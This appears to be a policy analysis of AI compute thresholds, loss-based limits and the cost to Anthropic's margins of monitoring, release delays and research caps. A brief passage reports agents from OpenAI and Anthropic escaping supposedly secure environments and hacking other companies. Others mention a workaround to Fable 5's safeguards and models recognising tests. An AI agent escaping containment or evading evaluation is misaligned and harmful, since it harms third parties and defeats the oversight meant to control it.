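Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, added that public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high. A forum post, backslashN's Shortform (2026), quotes a remark that many of the models used "considerably less" and reports a clarification on Twitter that the totals include reinforcement learning and other post-training.

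The word "most" allows exceptions, and outsiders have had to guess which models those are. Replying to backslashN, the commenter Vladimir Nesov points out that Fable and Mythos, Anthropic's strongest models, could both have used more than 10^26 FLOP. Nesov's figure of 3 × 10^26 FLOP for Fable 5.0 is a guess.

The disclosure matters most for laws with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Under SB 53, one training run above that threshold makes a company a frontier developer, so Anthropic would remain covered even if only Fable had crossed it. But the duty to publish a transparency report applies to each new frontier model. A company with one model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and five trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP would have to publish a report only for the first. A rival with six equally capable models, all trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, would have no duties under the law.

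The consequences are less clear at 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in the EU and in California's AB 1, because a model that used "considerably less" than 10^26 might have used 4 × 10^25, which is above that threshold, or 8 × 10^24, which is below it. The disclosure also casts doubt on counts of large models. Kumar and Manning's median forecast of 24 models above 10^26 by the end of 2026 relies on public estimates. If outsiders have overestimated other developers' training runs as they did Anthropic's, the true number is lower.

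These figures test only the link between compute and capability in Heim and Koessler's chain. They don't show that the models below 10^26 were dangerous, and METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models in mid-July were low. A regulator would still want to examine these models, because it can't know that a frontier model is safe until someone has tested it.

backslashN is more worried about international agreements to slow AI development, many of which would depend on monitoring large computing clusters. A hidden group with 1,000 H100s would need about ten months to perform 10^25 operations at 40% utilisation. If that were enough to train a dangerous model, inspectors would have to find much smaller clusters than planned. Nesov replies that it depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities require, which the disclosure doesn't reveal.

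### How better algorithms weaken a fixed threshold

Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to algorithmic progress. Developers have found better architectures, data and training methods, so they need less compute to reach a given level of capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year.

At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^26 / 6^t after t years. This falls to 10^25 when 6^t = 10, so t = log 10 / log 6 = 1.29 years, or about fifteen months. A developer could then build an equally capable model with a tenth of the compute, and at October 2026 prices its chip bill would fall from $190 million to $19 million. The table repeats the calculation for a slower and a faster rate, both chosen for illustration.

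| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time until 10^25 FLOP is enough | FLOP needed after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 25 months | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 6 times | 15 months | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 10 times | 12 months | 1.0 × 10^24 |

The rate makes a large difference over longer periods. President Biden's order set the threshold of 10^26 FLOP in October 2023. If efficiency had improved threefold a year since, a model that needed 10^26 FLOP then would need about 3 × 10^24 in December 2026. At sixfold a year, it would need only about 3 × 10^23, which costs well under $1 million. Few people would defend the second figure as a literal forecast, partly because efficiency gains depend on the size of the training run.

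Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. A mixture-of-experts design might improve efficiency by only 1.1 times at 10^20 FLOP but by four times at 10^25. If many innovations work this way, no single yearly rate of improvement applies to all developers. Large developers benefit most, and a small group can't assume that its own runs will improve sixfold. This would slow the spread of dangerous capabilities to small developers, but it wouldn't help with a large developer that stays just below 10^26 FLOP.

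If, as Nesov guesses, new training methods in 2026 tripled efficiency and Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, a developer would still need about 10^26 FLOP to match it, and more to match Fable 5.2. On these rough numbers, the threshold would still cover models that match the strongest public ones for now.

Developers have also been using more compute, which partly hides the problem. Heim and Koessler reported in 2024 that the compute used in large training runs was growing about fourfold a year. Combined with a sixfold annual gain in efficiency, that would be equivalent to a 24-fold annual increase in compute with unchanged methods. A threshold that counts only operations reflects only the fourfold growth.

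Heim and Koessler discuss "effective compute", the number of operations multiplied by the gain in efficiency since a base year. If efficiency rises sixfold a year, a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026 would count as 1.8 × 10^27 FLOP in 2024 terms. Effective compute is a better guide to capability, but a regulator would have to know how efficient each developer's methods are, and those methods are among a developer's most valuable secrets. Lowering the threshold is simpler, but a regulator that trusted the sixfold rate would have to cut it by about 14% every month, and each cut would bring in some models that pose no danger.

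### Reinforcement learning and distillation

Researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind argue that regularly updating compute thresholds is not enough, because developers now use compute in ways that have very different effects on capability. Updates might be enough if only pre-training algorithms were improving.

Their main example compares two OpenAI models: GPT-4o, released in 2024, and o1, which was trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Their best guess is that o1 started from GPT-4o and that its extra training took less than 10% of the compute used for GPT-4o's pre-training. At its highest reasoning setting, o1 scored 77% on a set of graduate-level science questions, against 48% for GPT-4o. On hard competition mathematics, the score rose from 50% to 95%. Spending the same compute on more pre-training would have made almost no difference. The comparison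 somewhat overstates the effect of training, because o1 also used more compute to answer each question.

DeepSeek's experimental model R1-Zero is a cleaner example. Its score on a US mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% after 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning, which used a fifth as much compute as pre-training.

Most laws count reinforcement learning, but they give each operation the same weight as an operation of pre-training. A model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training and 9 × 10^23 of reinforcement learning has a total of 9.9 × 10^24, just below the EU's threshold of 10^25. If each operation of reinforcement learning counted ten times, the total would be 1.8 × 10^25. But nobody knows the right weight, which probably varies with the quality of the pre-trained model and of the feedback during training. A developer could also dispute any weight the regulator chose.

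Part of the problem should go away as developers use more compute for reinforcement learning, because the extra operations count toward the total. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that this compute was growing tenfold every three to five months, a rate that can't have lasted long. Even at the slower end, it would have grown more than a thousandfold in sixteen months, yet most of Anthropic's totals for 2026 are still below 10^26 operations.

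Capabilities improved faster when these methods spread. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index of model capabilities grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. The timing fits the rise of reasoning models, though it doesn't prove they caused the change.

Distillation raises a different objection, because a small student model can gain abilities from a teacher model whose training compute the law doesn't count toward the student's total. Meta, for instance, distilled its smaller Llama 4 models from a much larger one called Behemoth. If the same company trains both, the best reply is to place duties on the company. Training the teacher brings the company under the law, which can then require it to test every student it releases. A rival that trains its own student on the teacher's answers would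 still escape these duties. Covering that rival would require a capability test or a rule that counts the teacher's compute, which the rival may not know.

### Inference compute and tools

A threshold on training compute also doesn't account for capabilities a model gains when it runs. Ansari's example, in which extra inference compute makes up for a hundredfold difference in training, is extreme, but the UK AI Security Institute's tests show that longer runs let agents finish much longer tasks. Tools can also add capabilities without further training. Epoch AI points to Claude Code, which gives a Claude model access to software and databases and makes it a far better programmer.

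Defenders of thresholds can reply that a developer pays for training once, while inference costs money each time. Few people could afford to run a small model at great length for millions of users. That cost protects against widespread misuse, but not against a single attack. At the prices in the previous section, one attempt of a billion tokens on a model with 200 billion active parameters costs about $760. An attacker with $100,000 could make about 130 attempts and would need only one to succeed.

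In its own, more modest reply, Epoch AI expects the most advanced capabilities to keep appearing first in models that use the most compute, so a threshold can still identify which models deserve scrutiny. A test with a large token budget and good tools can then estimate how capable those models will be in use. This works for the strongest models, but less well for an older model below the threshold that becomes dangerous when someone builds a better tool for it.

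### Reused models

Removing a model's safeguards takes very little compute and can make the model much more dangerous. A fine-tuning run that costs $50,000 uses less than 0.03% of the compute in a run of 10^26 FLOP. Neither the EU's one-third rule for modified models nor the thresholds in SB 1047 would cover it. A regulator that lowered those thresholds to cover such changes would also cover thousands of harmless adaptations, such as a bank retraining a model to sort its letters.

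Heim and Koessler, who wanted to count only pre-training, accepted this and cited estimates that later improvements could add as much capability as five to twenty times more training compute. A regulator can allow for this by setting the threshold lower. If it believed that models became dangerous at 10^26 FLOP, it could start examining them somewhere between 5 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The EU's threshold of 10^25 lies within that range, although its lawmakers didn't choose it by this calculation.

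The original developer could also test a version without safeguards before release, since an outsider might create one. This would be especially useful for an open-weight model, and it would place the cost on the company best able to pay. But the developer can't test every use its customers will find.

### Risk that depends on use

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected that the bill ignored where and how people use a model. A model that drafts letters for a hospital is less dangerous than the same model with access to the hospital's drug pumps, but the training compute is the same in both cases. Epoch AI suggests regulating some applications directly. Heim and Koessler also think most AI rules should not depend on compute, and they propose combining compute with the number of users to identify the models that society relies on most.

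Before release, though, a developer doesn't know how many users a model will have, and some of the worst risks arise before then. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic reached the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into other companies. In one of these cases, OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face. A trigger based on customers wouldn't have helped, because the danger came from the companies' own use of their agents. A compute threshold can at least apply during training, before anyone has used the model.

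Rules on applications therefore cover different dangers from thresholds on models. A hospital regulator can decide whether an AI system may control a drug pump, but it has no way of knowing whether a laboratory is running an unreleased model with internet access.

### What could replace compute

The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by experts Newsom convened after the veto, considered this choice before SB 53 became law. Ziosi and colleagues trace SB 53's "trust but verify" approach to the report. It sorted possible triggers into four groups: facts about the developer, the cost of making the model, the model's abilities and its effects on society. Among measures of cost it favoured compute, preferably combined with other measures. It was sceptical of triggers based only on general facts about a company, and it advised lawmakers to prepare to replace the metric as well as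 to raise or lower the threshold.

Under Section 22757.14 of the California Business and Professions Code, the state's yearly review of SB 53's tests must also aim for simple definitions. Training compute meets that aim fairly well. Each alternative gives up some simplicity to get closer to capability or to cover more of a developer's work.

| Trigger | What it measures | When the developer knows the result | How a developer could stay below it |
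|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Operations used to produce a model | Before training, as an estimate | Use more efficient methods, or distil from a larger model |
| Capability tests | Performance under test conditions | Mostly after training | Test with too little compute or without useful tools |
| Research spending | Money invested in AI development | From budgets and yearly accounts | Outsource research or record it as product work |
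| Revenue | Sales | At the end of the year | Keep the strongest models for internal use |
| Pretraining loss | How well a model predicts text before later training | Forecast before training, measured after pre-training | Shift work to reinforcement learning |

Capability tests come closest to measuring the risk itself, and they would have identified Anthropic's efficient models regardless of how much compute those models used. But the results depend on the tester's effort. Suppose a law covered any model that could complete ten-hour cybersecurity tasks. The UK institute's measurements of the effect of token budgets suggest that a developer could report two hours using a small budget, while an attacker using a larger one got 14. The law would have to specify the budget and tools, and update them as agents improved. Models may also become better at recognising tests, which could make the results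 less reliable even if the developer is honest.

Capability tests also come late. A developer can test a half-trained model, but by then it has already bought the compute, and anyone who steals the parameters doesn't have to wait for the final test. This is why Heim and Koessler rejected capability tests as a first filter, though they recommended them for deciding on safeguards.

A company-based trigger covers a developer that spends $1 billion a year on AI research, whether its latest model took 3 × 10^26 FLOP or 3 × 10^25. It also counts spending on experiments, which the EU's compute count leaves out. Developers discover efficient methods partly by running many experiments, and Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A final training run that uses little compute may therefore be the product of a very expensive research programme.

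The California report's doubts about company-based triggers are still reasonable when the trigger is revenue, which has little to do with danger. They apply less to spending on frontier research, which is closely related to what a company is building. A spending test still misses a small laboratory that copies an efficient method. The Governor of California's November proposals would avoid the choice of trigger by having the state set baseline standards for all AI companies. Read literally, that includes startups that train only small models, so legislators would probably still need some trigger.

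### Loss as a shared measure

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed another measure two weeks before Kaplan's disclosure. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that AI's abilities come mainly from training a model to predict a very large body of data, and that developers should track how well their models do this. The measure is pretraining loss:

loss = the average of −ln(p)

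Here p is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, and one that gave it 40% would have a loss of 0.92. Perplexity, another common form of the measure, is e raised to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

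Loss addresses the weakness that Anthropic's disclosure exposed. If a developer halves the compute a model needs, the loss still reflects how well the model predicts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers loss a good candidate for one of several measures. He quotes Tenobrus, a pseudonymous commentator from METR, who prefers loss to compute because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency.

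Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. They would promise not to cross a limit until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki's prediction that further transformative capabilities will appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70.

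OpenAI published the losses of 13 models on a fixed set of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. A drop of 0.1 would take four and a half years at the old rate and less than eight months at the new one. This change is also relevant to Heim and Koessler's expectation of gradual progress. A regulator that planned in 2025 to review its threshold every two years would have missed the whole acceleration. But the figures don't separate the effects of better algorithms from those of larger training runs, so they can't be converted into a yearly efficiency rate.

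Kaplan replied by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning, developers can shift it by changing how they train and test, and a limit would push them toward reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own.

*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) describes one of the comparisons behind the first objection. GPT-4o and o3, a later reasoning model, had almost the same loss, but GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026), a Japanese summary written by Claude, gives the same two scores and adds several other models from Kaplan's article.

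| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher. Loss is still useful, since GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than GPT-4o and scored ten points more, as Pachocki's argument predicts. Prediction and reinforcement learning both add capability, but loss measures only prediction.

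Comparing companies is harder still. According to oaoage, OpenAI and Anthropic each measured loss on their own code, so only the slopes of the two curves are comparable. Davidmanheim adds that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token. If two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 117, but one splits it into 130 tokens and the other into 180, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.65. Only the second would appear to have crossed a limit of 0.70. Measuring the loss per character would remove this distortion.

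A shared test set would make the numbers comparable, but developers could still influence them. A developer might train on the test questions of most benchmarks to look better, but under a loss limit it would want to look worse. It could leave some code out of pre-training, so that the model predicted the test code badly, and teach programming later through reinforcement learning. An auditor would have to inspect the training data to notice.

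Loss would be more useful as a trigger for closer scrutiny than as a limit on development. A developer gains less from manipulating the number if crossing the threshold leads to more testing instead of a halt. A regulator could also look at reinforcement learning separately, by counting its compute or testing the finished model. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's figures gives competitors a clearer picture of its position, and a company might resist disclosing such figures to a regulator that couldn't keep them secret.

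According to oaoage, Kaplan would track general capability, a model's ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research together. Anthropic plans to share such data with OpenAI and others. The speed-up is hard to measure, as the wide range in METR's estimate for Anthropic showed. Counting operations takes far less work, which is a large part of why legislators keep returning to it.

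## Anthropic's accounts and the effect of these duties on margins

Anthropic's disclosures about its models show how it uses compute but not what the compute costs. The cost figures come from the prospectus it had to publish before selling shares to the public in November 2026. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 November, added results for the third quarter, which ended on 30 September. Anyone can use these figures to estimate how much a monitoring duty, a delayed release or a research compute cap would reduce the company's profit.

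### Fast growth and a small loss

| | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.56 billion | $16.96 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure expense | $5.6 billion | $9.86 billion |
| All operating expenses | $10.6 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Operating result | Profit of $974 million | Loss of $567 million |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |

Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in three months, but its operating expenses grew by about two-thirds. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company blamed its operating loss mainly on $5.0 billion of compute bought under short-term commitments and $2.0 billion of charges for matching its employees' donations. The donation charges used no cash and were unrelated to running AI models. Without them, Anthropic would have made an operating profit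 of about $1.4 billion.

The adjusted margin leaves out stock pay and those donation charges. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) attributes the margin's fall from 19% to 15% largely to the expensive short-term compute. A 15% margin on $16.96 billion is an adjusted profit of about $2.5 billion, slightly more than in the second quarter.

Anthropic also reported a net loss of $23.3 billion for the quarter. Most of it reflects the rising value of notes that investors can convert into shares, so it is of little use for estimating what regulation would cost.

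### What the compute bill includes

Sacra's company profile *Anthropic* (2026) gives compute and infrastructure expense as $9.863 billion for the third quarter and $18.808 billion for the first nine months. It also reports that third-quarter revenue was 1.72 times that quarter's expense, which agrees with the revenue figure. Lorica's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) points out that the expense covers training and research as well as serving customers.

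To estimate the cost of monitoring customers' requests, we need to know how much of Anthropic's compute expense goes on serving them. The accounts suggest that the share was about 27% in the first half of 2026. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that serving customers cost $2.4 billion in that half, and subtracting the third quarter from Sacra's nine-month total leaves $8.9 billion of compute expense for the same period. Before the prospectus came out, the investment analysts at 22V Research (2026) assumed that Anthropic sold half of its working capacity to customers.

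That percentage is an estimate. The $2.4 billion is reported as "cost of revenue", which may include some costs other than compute and may leave out compute used by free users. Kahn also gives $9.7 billion as the computing and infrastructure cost of research in the same six months, which is more than the whole compute expense. The $9.7 billion probably covers all research and development, including salaries.

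Anthropic's serving cost of $2.4 billion, on first-half revenue of $16.3 billion, leaves about 85 cents of each dollar for research, staff and profit. Palazzolo uses the same percentage in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. Because serving takes up a small share of revenue, a large percentage increase in serving compute can have a small effect on the company's operating margin.

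### Commitments of $895 billion

The amended prospectus lists about $895.4 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. According to Sacra, about half falls due before 2031 and most of the rest between 2031 and 2045. The October filing left the total blank, and reporters who added up the individual deals got lower figures. For example, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives a range of $542 billion to $567 billion.

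Of the total, $69.8 billion is due in the twelve months after September 2026, and this is the most useful part for a study of margins. It averages $17.5 billion a quarter, slightly more than Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. The company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, so it can pay, but it must keep growing quickly to earn the money back.

Kahn describes a mismatch between these contracts and the company's sales. Anthropic owes much of the money regardless of how much compute it uses, while many customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. At the end of September, customers had contracted to buy another $13.8 billion of services, less than one quarter's revenue.

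The prospectus states that short-term compute costs "significantly more" than comparable multi-year capacity but doesn't give the difference. The table shows the extra cost at several assumed premiums for the third quarter, when Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute.

| Assumed premium over long-term prices | Extra cost in the quarter | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | $1.0 billion | 5.9% |
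| 50% | $1.7 billion | 9.8% |
| 100% | $2.5 billion | 14.7% |

Anthropic's compute expense grew faster than its revenue in the third quarter. If it had grown at the same rate as revenue, it would have been about $1.7 billion lower. A 50% premium would explain that difference, but Anthropic may also have bought more compute for research, so the difference doesn't establish the true premium.

Anthropic plans to replace the short-term compute with capacity from Anthropic Direct, a programme under which partners build and run data centres and Anthropic leases the computing equipment. Until those centres open, any extra compute needed for a new duty will have to come from scarce and expensive chips. Forlini adds that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, the main suppliers, also need compute for their own AI products and could meet those needs first.

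### The cost of monitoring

A simple model gives the cost of monitoring when the developer can buy the extra compute it needs:

cost = k × s × C

Here C is total compute expense, s is the share spent on serving customers, and k is the compute that monitoring adds as a fraction of serving compute. Dividing the cost by revenue gives the loss of margin in percentage points.

For the third quarter, C was $9.86 billion. If s was one half, serving cost $4.93 billion, and a 5% overhead would have added $247 million. That is 1.5% of revenue and would have cut the adjusted margin from 15% to 13.5%. The table also uses the 27% share from the first-half accounts. The overheads of 1% and 24% are close to Anthropic's published estimates for its newer and older classifiers, and 5% is an illustration.

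| Overhead (k) | Cost if s is one half | Margin lost | Cost if s is 27% | Margin lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $49 million | 0.3 points | $27 million | 0.2 points |
| 5% | $247 million | 1.5 points | $133 million | 0.8 points |
| 24% | $1.18 billion | 7.0 points | $639 million | 3.8 points |

These costs are for adding a whole monitoring system where there was none. Anthropic already runs classifiers, and its reported margin includes their cost, so a law that required only what it does now would add almost nothing. A law that raised the overhead from 1% to 5% would lower the margin by about 1.2 percentage points if s is 50%, and by about 0.6 if s is 27%.

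The model uses the average price of compute, but Anthropic would have to buy extra capacity at the current price. If short-term compute costs 50% more than long-term compute, and just over half of the quarter's compute spending went to short-term compute, each extra unit costs about 25% more than the average. The 5% overhead with s at one half would then cost $308 million, or 1.8 points.

A duty to monitor AI agents inside the company would cover more than the compute used to serve customers. A 5% overhead on all the compute Anthropic paid for would have cost $493 million in the third quarter, or 2.9 percentage points of margin. This is an upper limit, because the arithmetic of a training run doesn't need to be checked by a classifier. The agents that write code and run experiments use an unpublished share of research compute.

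Staff and paperwork would cost a company of this size much less. If audits, reports, outside evaluators and extra tests cost $100 million a year, a deliberately high assumption, they would add $25 million to quarterly costs and lower the margin by 0.15 percentage points.

### When there is no compute to buy

The model doesn't apply if the developer can't buy more chips at any reasonable price. According to Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, Anthropic has to limit usage, delay new customers or find scarcer compute elsewhere when data centres open late. In the first two cases, monitoring takes capacity away from paying customers.

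With a 5% overhead, a request that used 100 units of compute uses 105, so the same chips can handle 95.2% (100/105) as many requests. If sales had fallen in proportion, Anthropic would have lost about $807 million of third-quarter revenue. Its costs would have stayed the same, because it would have run the same chips.

| Overhead | Revenue displaced | Adjusted margin afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | 15.0% |
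| 1% | $168 million | 14.1% |
| 5% | $807 million | 10.7% |
| 24% | $3.28 billion | −5.4% |

The difference from the first model is large because a dollar of serving compute brings in about six dollars of sales if s is 27%. A developer that takes compute from customers instead of buying more therefore loses about six dollars of sales for each dollar it saves. A shortage costs more when the developer's service is more profitable.

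Actual losses would probably be smaller than those in the table. A company short of chips would first restrict free users and its least profitable customers, and it could raise prices to reduce demand. It could also move compute from research to serving. If serving used 27% of the compute, a 5% overhead on serving would take about 1.3% of the total, and a developer might prefer running slightly fewer experiments to turning away customers.

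If demand instead falls short of the computing capacity Anthropic has contracted for, some of its chips will sit idle, and running a classifier on them will cost little more than the electricity. Monitoring would then barely affect profit, though the unused capacity would already have reduced it far more.

### Customers lost to monitoring

Effective monitoring can also reduce sales, because it removes paying customers who break the rules. According to Sacra, Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms contributed 5% to 7% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. At that share, they would account for $0.8 billion to $1.2 billion of third-quarter revenue. If monitoring found and removed all of them immediately, the lost sales would be several times the compute cost of a 5% overhead.

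This is a loose upper estimate of what a safety law would cost, though. Some customers who broke commercial terms may have posed no danger. Anthropic also enforces its policies without a law, and when chips are scarce, other customers can use the capacity freed by banned accounts.

Legitimate customers can leave too. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions Fable's data retention rule in explaining slower third-quarter growth, along with disappointing versions of Opus, a strong new OpenAI model and possibly a seasonal dip. Nobody has separated these effects. If the retention rule alone had deterred 2% of sales, the loss would have been about $340 million, more than any estimate above of the cost of adding 5% to serving compute when the company can buy the extra chips.

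### The June 2026 stoppage

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying. *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026) reports that the order came three days after the models' launch.

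Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards. It said the demonstration it reviewed revealed only a few minor software weaknesses, and that other public models could find them too. In late June the Commerce Secretary let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for trusted cybersecurity specialists but kept Fable 5 restricted (Constantin, 2026, *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*). Fable 5's users regained access from 1 July (Moon, 2026, *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*).

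The models were therefore unavailable to most customers for 18 full days, all in the second quarter. Anthropic's revenue still grew 144% that quarter, and the company made its first operating profit in at least six quarters. Customers could keep using its other models, and few had had time to build anything on the new ones.

Anthropic hasn't published how much it lost in sales. Suppose the two models would have brought in a tenth of the quarter's average daily revenue, or $12.7 million a day, and that none of their customers switched to another Claude model. The stoppage would then have cost about $229 million, or 2% of the quarter's revenue. If half of the spending had moved to other Claude models, the loss would have been half as large.

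Some customers suffered more than the average customer. Legion LegalTech, a California company whose Canadian developers were using Fable to build software for lawyers, filed a federal complaint arguing that the government had no authority to impose the restriction. Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic's $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed* reports Legion's claim that the harm was "immediate, irreparable and existential". A customer harmed this way may split its work between two suppliers, which would reduce Anthropic's sales long after the order ends.

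The length of such an order is also hard to predict. David Linthicum, a cloud-computing analyst quoted in Fortune (2026), expected the dispute to end within 48 hours, but it lasted more than two weeks. Linthicum also expected another dispute to follow in six weeks and warned of a "chilling effect" on research, because developers may hesitate to release a model that the government could withdraw days later.

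### A planned delay

The June order interrupted sales without warning, while a licensing law such as the MONITOR Act would delay them by a more predictable period. The cost of such a delay depends on its length, the sales the new model would bring in, and how many customers would buy something else from the developer in the meantime:

lost revenue = days of delay × daily sales of the new model × share of those sales lost

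According to Lorica, models released in the six months before September brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. If one new model accounted for a third of that quarter's revenue, it would bring in about $61 million a day. The table shows how much revenue Anthropic would lose if that model's release were delayed, for two lengths of delay.

| Share of the new model's sales lost | 30-day delay | 90-day delay |
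|---|---|---|
| 5% | $92 million | $276 million |
| 20% | $369 million | $1.1 billion |
| 50% | $921 million | $2.8 billion |

The first row might fit a delay that binds every large developer, so that customers have nothing better to switch to, and the last might fit one that applies only to Anthropic while a rival launches a stronger model. Even in the middle row, the loss is about $12 million a day, more than twice the $5 million assumed earlier for the MONITOR Act. Anthropic would save some serving costs on the lost sales, roughly 15% if the first-half ratio holds.

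A developer may not recover the sales it loses while waiting for a review. If it replaces each model after six months, a one-month wait cuts the model's time as its newest by a sixth, unless the replacement is also late. Finishing the review in a week can therefore save the developer more than removing an audit or reporting requirement could.

### What a research cap would do to profit

SB 27's cap would work differently, leaving Anthropic with the same compute but fewer permitted uses for it. As a rough guide to scale, the research share falls from 66% to 20% in Dean and Larsen's illustration. Applied to Anthropic's third-quarter compute expense, that drop would cut research compute from $6.5 billion to $2.0 billion and free the other $4.5 billion.

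If the contracts are fixed and the freed chips sit idle, Anthropic's profit for the quarter doesn't change, but it gets less research for its money. The company would have paid for the compute either way, and it records research as an expense in the period when it happens.

Anthropic could instead sell the capacity, but selling all of it would mean providing about 2.7 times as much service as in the third quarter. It couldn't do that at once without cutting prices, and existing customers would pay the lower prices too. The table compares four outcomes, starting from the actual results, keeping all costs fixed and using assumed changes in price and usage.

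| What happens | Revenue | Adjusted profit | Adjusted margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chips sit idle and sales don't change | $17.0 billion | $2.5 billion | 15% |
| Prices fall by 20% and usage rises by 40% | $19.0 billion | $4.6 billion | 24% |
| Prices fall by 20% and usage rises by 20% | $16.3 billion | $1.9 billion | 11% |
| The chips sit idle and rivals take 10% of sales | $15.3 billion | $0.8 billion | 6% |

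A 20% price cut reduces revenue unless usage rises by at least 25%. Recent growth suggests that demand could eventually absorb much of the capacity. If growth continued at the third quarter's rate of 47% and prices stayed the same, usage would reach 2.7 times its starting level in about eight months. A cap might therefore raise Anthropic's profit for a while, particularly when the company lacks enough compute to serve its customers.

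The commitments complicate this because the amount of compute keeps growing. If Anthropic spends the $69.8 billion due in the year after September and only 20% of the compute may go to research, it must find other uses for about $56 billion of it. At the third-quarter rate, and assuming Dean and Larsen's 66% research share, those other uses came to about $13 billion a year. To avoid idle machines, they would have to grow fourfold within twelve months.

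Anthropic could also let short-term contracts lapse. Dropping $1 billion of idle compute a quarter would have added 5.9 points to the third-quarter margin. But the cap is a percentage of the company's total compute, so under a 20% cap the company would also lose about $200 million of permitted research a quarter. A developer that valued research highly might keep paying for idle chips to protect its research allowance.

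The more serious cost would come later, from weaker models. Lorica warns that cutting research might raise margins temporarily but give competitors an opening. With costs fixed by contract, a 15% fall in revenue would have wiped out the third quarter's adjusted profit. The deployment lag would have a similar delayed effect.

Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus shows that Anthropic takes this danger seriously. He says the company's central plan is to have its AI improve its AI, and that it expects to lose to rivals if the plan fails. He also concludes that Anthropic will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. SB 27 would slow only the largest developers, and Sacra notes that customers already have cheaper alternatives in Chinese open-weight models.

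### Passing costs on to customers

If monitoring costs 1.5% of revenue, Anthropic could recover the money by raising prices by 1.5%, provided that customers bought just as much. Fable 5.1 costs $50 per million output tokens, according to Sacra, so its price would rise to about $50.73. A 24% overhead would require a 7% increase, to about $53.50. Both estimates assume that serving takes half of the compute. If it takes 27%, the increases would be roughly half as large.

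Customers would probably buy somewhat less, and because margins are high, each lost sale would reduce profit substantially. On the same assumptions, the 1.5% price increase would leave Anthropic worse off if it reduced usage by more than about 2%. Nearly four-fifths of the company's revenue comes from usage-based charges, and many of the customers who pay them can switch to another developer with little notice.

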